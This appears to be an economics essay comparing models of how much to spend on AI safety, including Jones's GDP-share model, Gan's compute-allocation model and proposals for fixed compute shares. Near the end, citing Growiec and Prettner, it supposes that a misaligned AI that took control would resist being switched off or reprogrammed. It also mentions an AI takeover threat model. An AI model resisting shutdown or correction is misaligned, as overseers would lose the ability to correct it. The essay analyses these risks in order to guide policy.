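Jones compares AI with Covid-19. In 2020 Americans worked and went out less, giving up nearly 4% of GDP, to avoid a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4% to be the right amount. Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid clearly killed people and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. AI safety spending also lacks the quick feedback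 available in 2020, when people who stayed at home could see infections fall within weeks.

### The best amount in Jones's model

To find the best amount, Jones considers a typical person with income *y* who spends *x* on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, *c* = *y* − *x*. The chance of catastrophe, *δ*(*x*), falls as spending rises. If *u* measures the value of consumption now, *V* the value of the life that follows if there is no catastrophe, and *β* how much less the future counts than the present, the person chooses *x* to make this as large as possible:

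*u*(*y* − *x*) + (1 − *δ*(*x*)) × *βV*.

At the best amount, *u*′(*c*) = −*δ*′(*x*) × *βV*. The left side is what one more dollar would be worth if the person consumed it. The right side is the fall in risk which that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rewrites the condition in terms of *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

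Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by a year's consumption of $56,000, or about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For his main results, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years, that at most half of it could be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of this removable risk. In his model, the best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best amount is 7.2%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs.

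These recommendations look far too high for the assumptions behind them. Because the danger comes ten years from now, Jones values the life that would follow at about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1% risk is then worth 0.5% of 120, or 60% of a year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve only half of that benefit, worth 30% of a year's GDP. Yet the model's recommended spending over the decade is almost 1.6 years' GDP.

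The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this March 2025 draft. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of a life in single years of consumption, so a life counts for ten times too much compared with the cost. The table gives the best yearly spending with and without the mismatch. The last column and the last two rows are calculated from Jones's formula.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Jones's formula | With matching units |
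|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With matching units, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The case for spending is still strong for people who think the danger is large. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If people also valued one future generation as large as the present one, optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 5% of GDP even at a risk of 1%.

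Lashkari doubts that such surveys are a sound basis for policy, because answers depend on how the question is framed and people tend to overstate small probabilities. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions presupposed the existential-risk perspective.

### What the first billions achieve

The assumption about effectiveness is at least as doubtful as the assumption about risk. No country has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety, so nobody can say what that would achieve. Lashkari put all American investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, and spending on preventing climate change at 0.6% to 1.2%.

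In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem by asking whether particular measures are worth their cost, as governments already do for roads and medicines. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and start from published estimates that the chance of one over the next century is 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 17%, which comes to 1.85% per decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in one within ten years is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

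Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should do much more about these dangers even if future generations don't matter at all. They prefer this argument to one based on the immense number of people who might live in the future, because that argument would also justify demanding extreme sacrifices from the present generation, which voters would never accept.

Even a very small reduction in risk can justify the cost of a safety measure. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $10 billion programme is worth it if it lowers each person's chance of dying by 3 in a million. In Jones's baseline, $10 billion would lower it by only about 1.2 in a million, which is why the optimal spending in the corrected model is zero.

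No experiment could distinguish 1 in a million from 3 in a million, so the model's recommendation depends on a number that nobody can measure. But Jones's formula probably underestimates the value of small programmes. It makes the first billion dollars barely more useful than the hundredth, whereas a sensible government would fund the most promising work first. Small budgets are therefore much easier to justify than Jones's large ones.

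### How much risk would be worth taking

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a planner acting for all of humanity should allow it. If the planner refuses, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. If the planner allows it, AI takes over the economy and either kills everyone at once or raises consumption growth to perhaps 30% a year.

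How much spending the argument can justify depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose a person consumes 100 times what they need to survive, and AI could raise this to 10,000 times. If value rises with the logarithm of consumption, it doubles, so the person could accept up to a 50% chance of death. If value is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is that multiple, it rises only from 0.99 to 0.9999. The person should then refuse any chance of death above 1%, because they already have nearly everything that consumption can give them.

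Growiec and Prettner do the same calculation over the whole future. The table gives their results for growth of 30% a year, with the future discounted by 3% a year.

| Risk aversion | Highest chance of immediate extinction the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

They prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how people behave. But they warn that these estimates come from ordinary choices about money and may not apply to how humanity should treat its own extinction. The model also leaves out the lives that AI could save. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates, a conclusion close to Andreessen's argument against delay.

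Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their results also suggest that even good safety spending may not be enough to justify building the AI. Cutting the risk of doom from 10% to 6% could be an excellent use of money, but a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would still refuse to build it. They mention that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have all estimated this risk at around 10% to 25%.

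### Dividing one developer's compute

A developer that spends more compute on safety has to take it from other uses. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a single regulated developer that at first gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. As in Gan's model of racing developers, the dangerous period before AI surpasses human experts lasts 18 months at full speed, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

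Safety research builds up knowledge that makes all later work less dangerous. Diverting compute to it from customers gives them less service but doesn't delay AI development. If the compute comes from capability research instead, progress slows, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate but makes everyone wait longer for the finished AI.

Gan first assumes that customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months. If the developer divides its compute the same way throughout, this frees enough compute to raise safety research from 5% to 14.8% of the total, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If the developer does most of the safety research early, the same cut in service lowers the chance to 51%. Under that plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and is back to 5% by the time the AI is halfway to its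 final capability.

Starting early helps because knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the danger. Customers also lose less at the start, when the developer has fewer chips and weaker models.

Whether the compute for safety should come from customers or capability research depends on whether customers can use capability research's compute as soon as the AI is finished. If they can, any delay in finishing it hurts them a lot, so the compute for safety should come from their share. If they can't, a delay does less harm, and capability research should give up some of the compute. Capability research should also contribute when it already takes more than about 64% of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of the company's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That suggests Anthropic should slow its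 capability research, although the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models.

Each further sacrifice by customers achieves less. The table gives Gan's results when customers pay for everything and the developer times the research well.

| Service customers give up | Chance of catastrophe | Fall for each extra 1% of service given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | – |
| 11.5% | 51% | 2.1 points |
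| 34.5% | 36% | 0.65 points |
| 69.1% | 30% | 0.17 points |

This decline follows partly from Gan's assumptions about safety research. Half of what the developer normally learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from work such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

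All of these percentages follow from risks that Gan assumed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the well-timed plan cuts it to 14%, and if the chance is 5%, the plan cuts it to 2.6%. Gan also assumed that safety research works well enough for a 12-month pause at the start to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the research were only a quarter as effective, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 97.9%, and raising the safety share to about 14.5% would lower it only to 96.8%.

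Moving compute to safety can even do harm in this model. Part of the danger builds up with each month that people use an AI system of a given strength. If the developer learns nothing from the safety research, taking compute from capability research only makes the dangerous period longer, which raises the risk.

### Proposals for a fixed share

Several proposals would set a number for safety spending. Gan mentions that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is several times the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for one week in 2026. In Gan's baseline, the two kinds of research together take 55% of compute, so a third of that would be about 18% of the total.

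A forum post by ptd (2026), *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks developers to promise a quarter of their compute to safety once their models reach a certain score on a capability index. It bases that fraction on nuclear power plants, where safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of construction costs. But that money goes to things like concrete containment buildings, whose purpose and strength are known. A developer can't infer from the nuclear figure whether it has enough good safety projects to use a quarter of its compute.

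The compute reallocation plan of November 2026 limits capability research without setting a share for safety. In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%. Filters against misuse and research that doesn't make models more capable each rise from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use the year to prepare stricter rules.

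This plan has an advantage over a minimum share for safety, because the developer doesn't have to find useful safety work for every chip it takes away from capability research. If it runs out of good safety projects, it can use the chips to serve customers. A developer that has to meet a minimum might run pointless experiments or relabel other research as safety.

A fixed share also ignores timing, which matters a great deal in Gan's model, but it is easier to check than a plan that changes every few months. Gan finds that a regulator who chooses a constant split before knowing how well safety research works could do nearly as well as one who chooses the best constant split afterwards. This no longer holds if safety research also makes models more capable. A regulator who doesn't know that in advance could leave the chance of catastrophe about six percentage points higher than necessary.

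### Preventing disasters or preparing for them

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that policy should not rest on estimates like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call a risk speculative if we don't know whether it is zero, and they include catastrophes caused by misaligned superintelligence. They would rather make society more resilient to whatever goes wrong. They suggest measures such as early warning systems, rules for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and help for defenders, such as software developers, in using AI themselves. They also warn that trying to prevent disaster by keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create single points of failure.

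Much of this is loss reduction, like sprinklers, and it has a practical advantage over a developer's own safety work. Better alignment at one company protects people only from that company's models. A hospital that can restore its records within an hour of a cyberattack is safer whichever model the attackers used, and even if they used no AI.

Supporters of prevention can reply that resilience is useless against a loss nobody can recover from. Growiec and Prettner argue that developers must solve alignment on the first critical attempt, because a misaligned AI that had taken control would not let anyone switch it off or reprogram it. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and better preparation would cut the damage by 30% if people can recover. The preparation saves $30 billion on average if they can always recover, $15 billion if they can recover in half the cases, and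 nothing if they never can.

A risk can be speculative without being small. If the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it is 1% on average, and someone who must decide today should treat it much like a known risk of 1%. But research may reveal which figure is right, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this favours finding out more and taking steps that are easy to reverse. It is a weaker argument for waiting if the catastrophe could happen before research settles the question.

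Lashkari raises the possibility that people dislike unknown odds more than known ones. This wouldn't clearly favour a larger safety budget. People with this dislike might plan for the highest plausible risk, which would mean spending more. But the effectiveness of safety work is unknown too, and planning for the worst case would also mean assuming that the money achieves very little.

### When the next dollar is a bad bet

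A safety programme can be well worth its total cost and still be too large. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and each additional $10 billion of safety spending lowers its chance as follows.

| Total spending | Chance of disaster | What the last $10 billion saves on average |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 6% (down from 10%) | $40 billion |
| $20 billion | 4.5% | $15 billion |
| $30 billion | 3.8% | $7 billion |
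| $40 billion | 3.5% | $3 billion |

The full $40 billion saves $65 billion, so a defender could truthfully say that the programme pays for itself. But the last $20 billion saves only $10 billion. Given what is known when the money is spent, that part of the spending is wasted, even if it later turns out to have stopped a disaster.

Returns might fall like this because researchers pursue the best ideas first, or because there is a shortage of people. If a developer has 20 experienced safety researchers and each can supervise four newcomers, the first 80 recruits may be very useful. The next 80 would have no supervisor, and helping them would take supervisors' time away from the first 80. Hiring experts away from another developer's safety team could leave the world with no more safety research than before. AI agents may relieve the shortage where progress is easy to measure, but someone still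 has to decide which problems they should work on.

The money may also do more good outside the company. The second $10 billion in the table is worth its cost, but spending it on the developer's own programme is a mistake if the same money would save $25 billion by helping hospitals and power companies withstand attacks.

When a developer doesn't know whether a programme works, it can often pay for a trial first. Suppose a $10 billion programme has a 20% chance of cutting the risk from 10% to 6%, and otherwise does nothing. It saves $8 billion on average, which is less than it costs. Now suppose a $100 million trial would show whether it works. There is a 20% chance that the developer then spends $10 billion and saves $40 billion, so the trial is worth $6 billion on average, or 60 times its cost. There is an 80% chance that the trial shows the programme is useless, in which case the developer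 has spent $100 million and can avoid spending the $10 billion.
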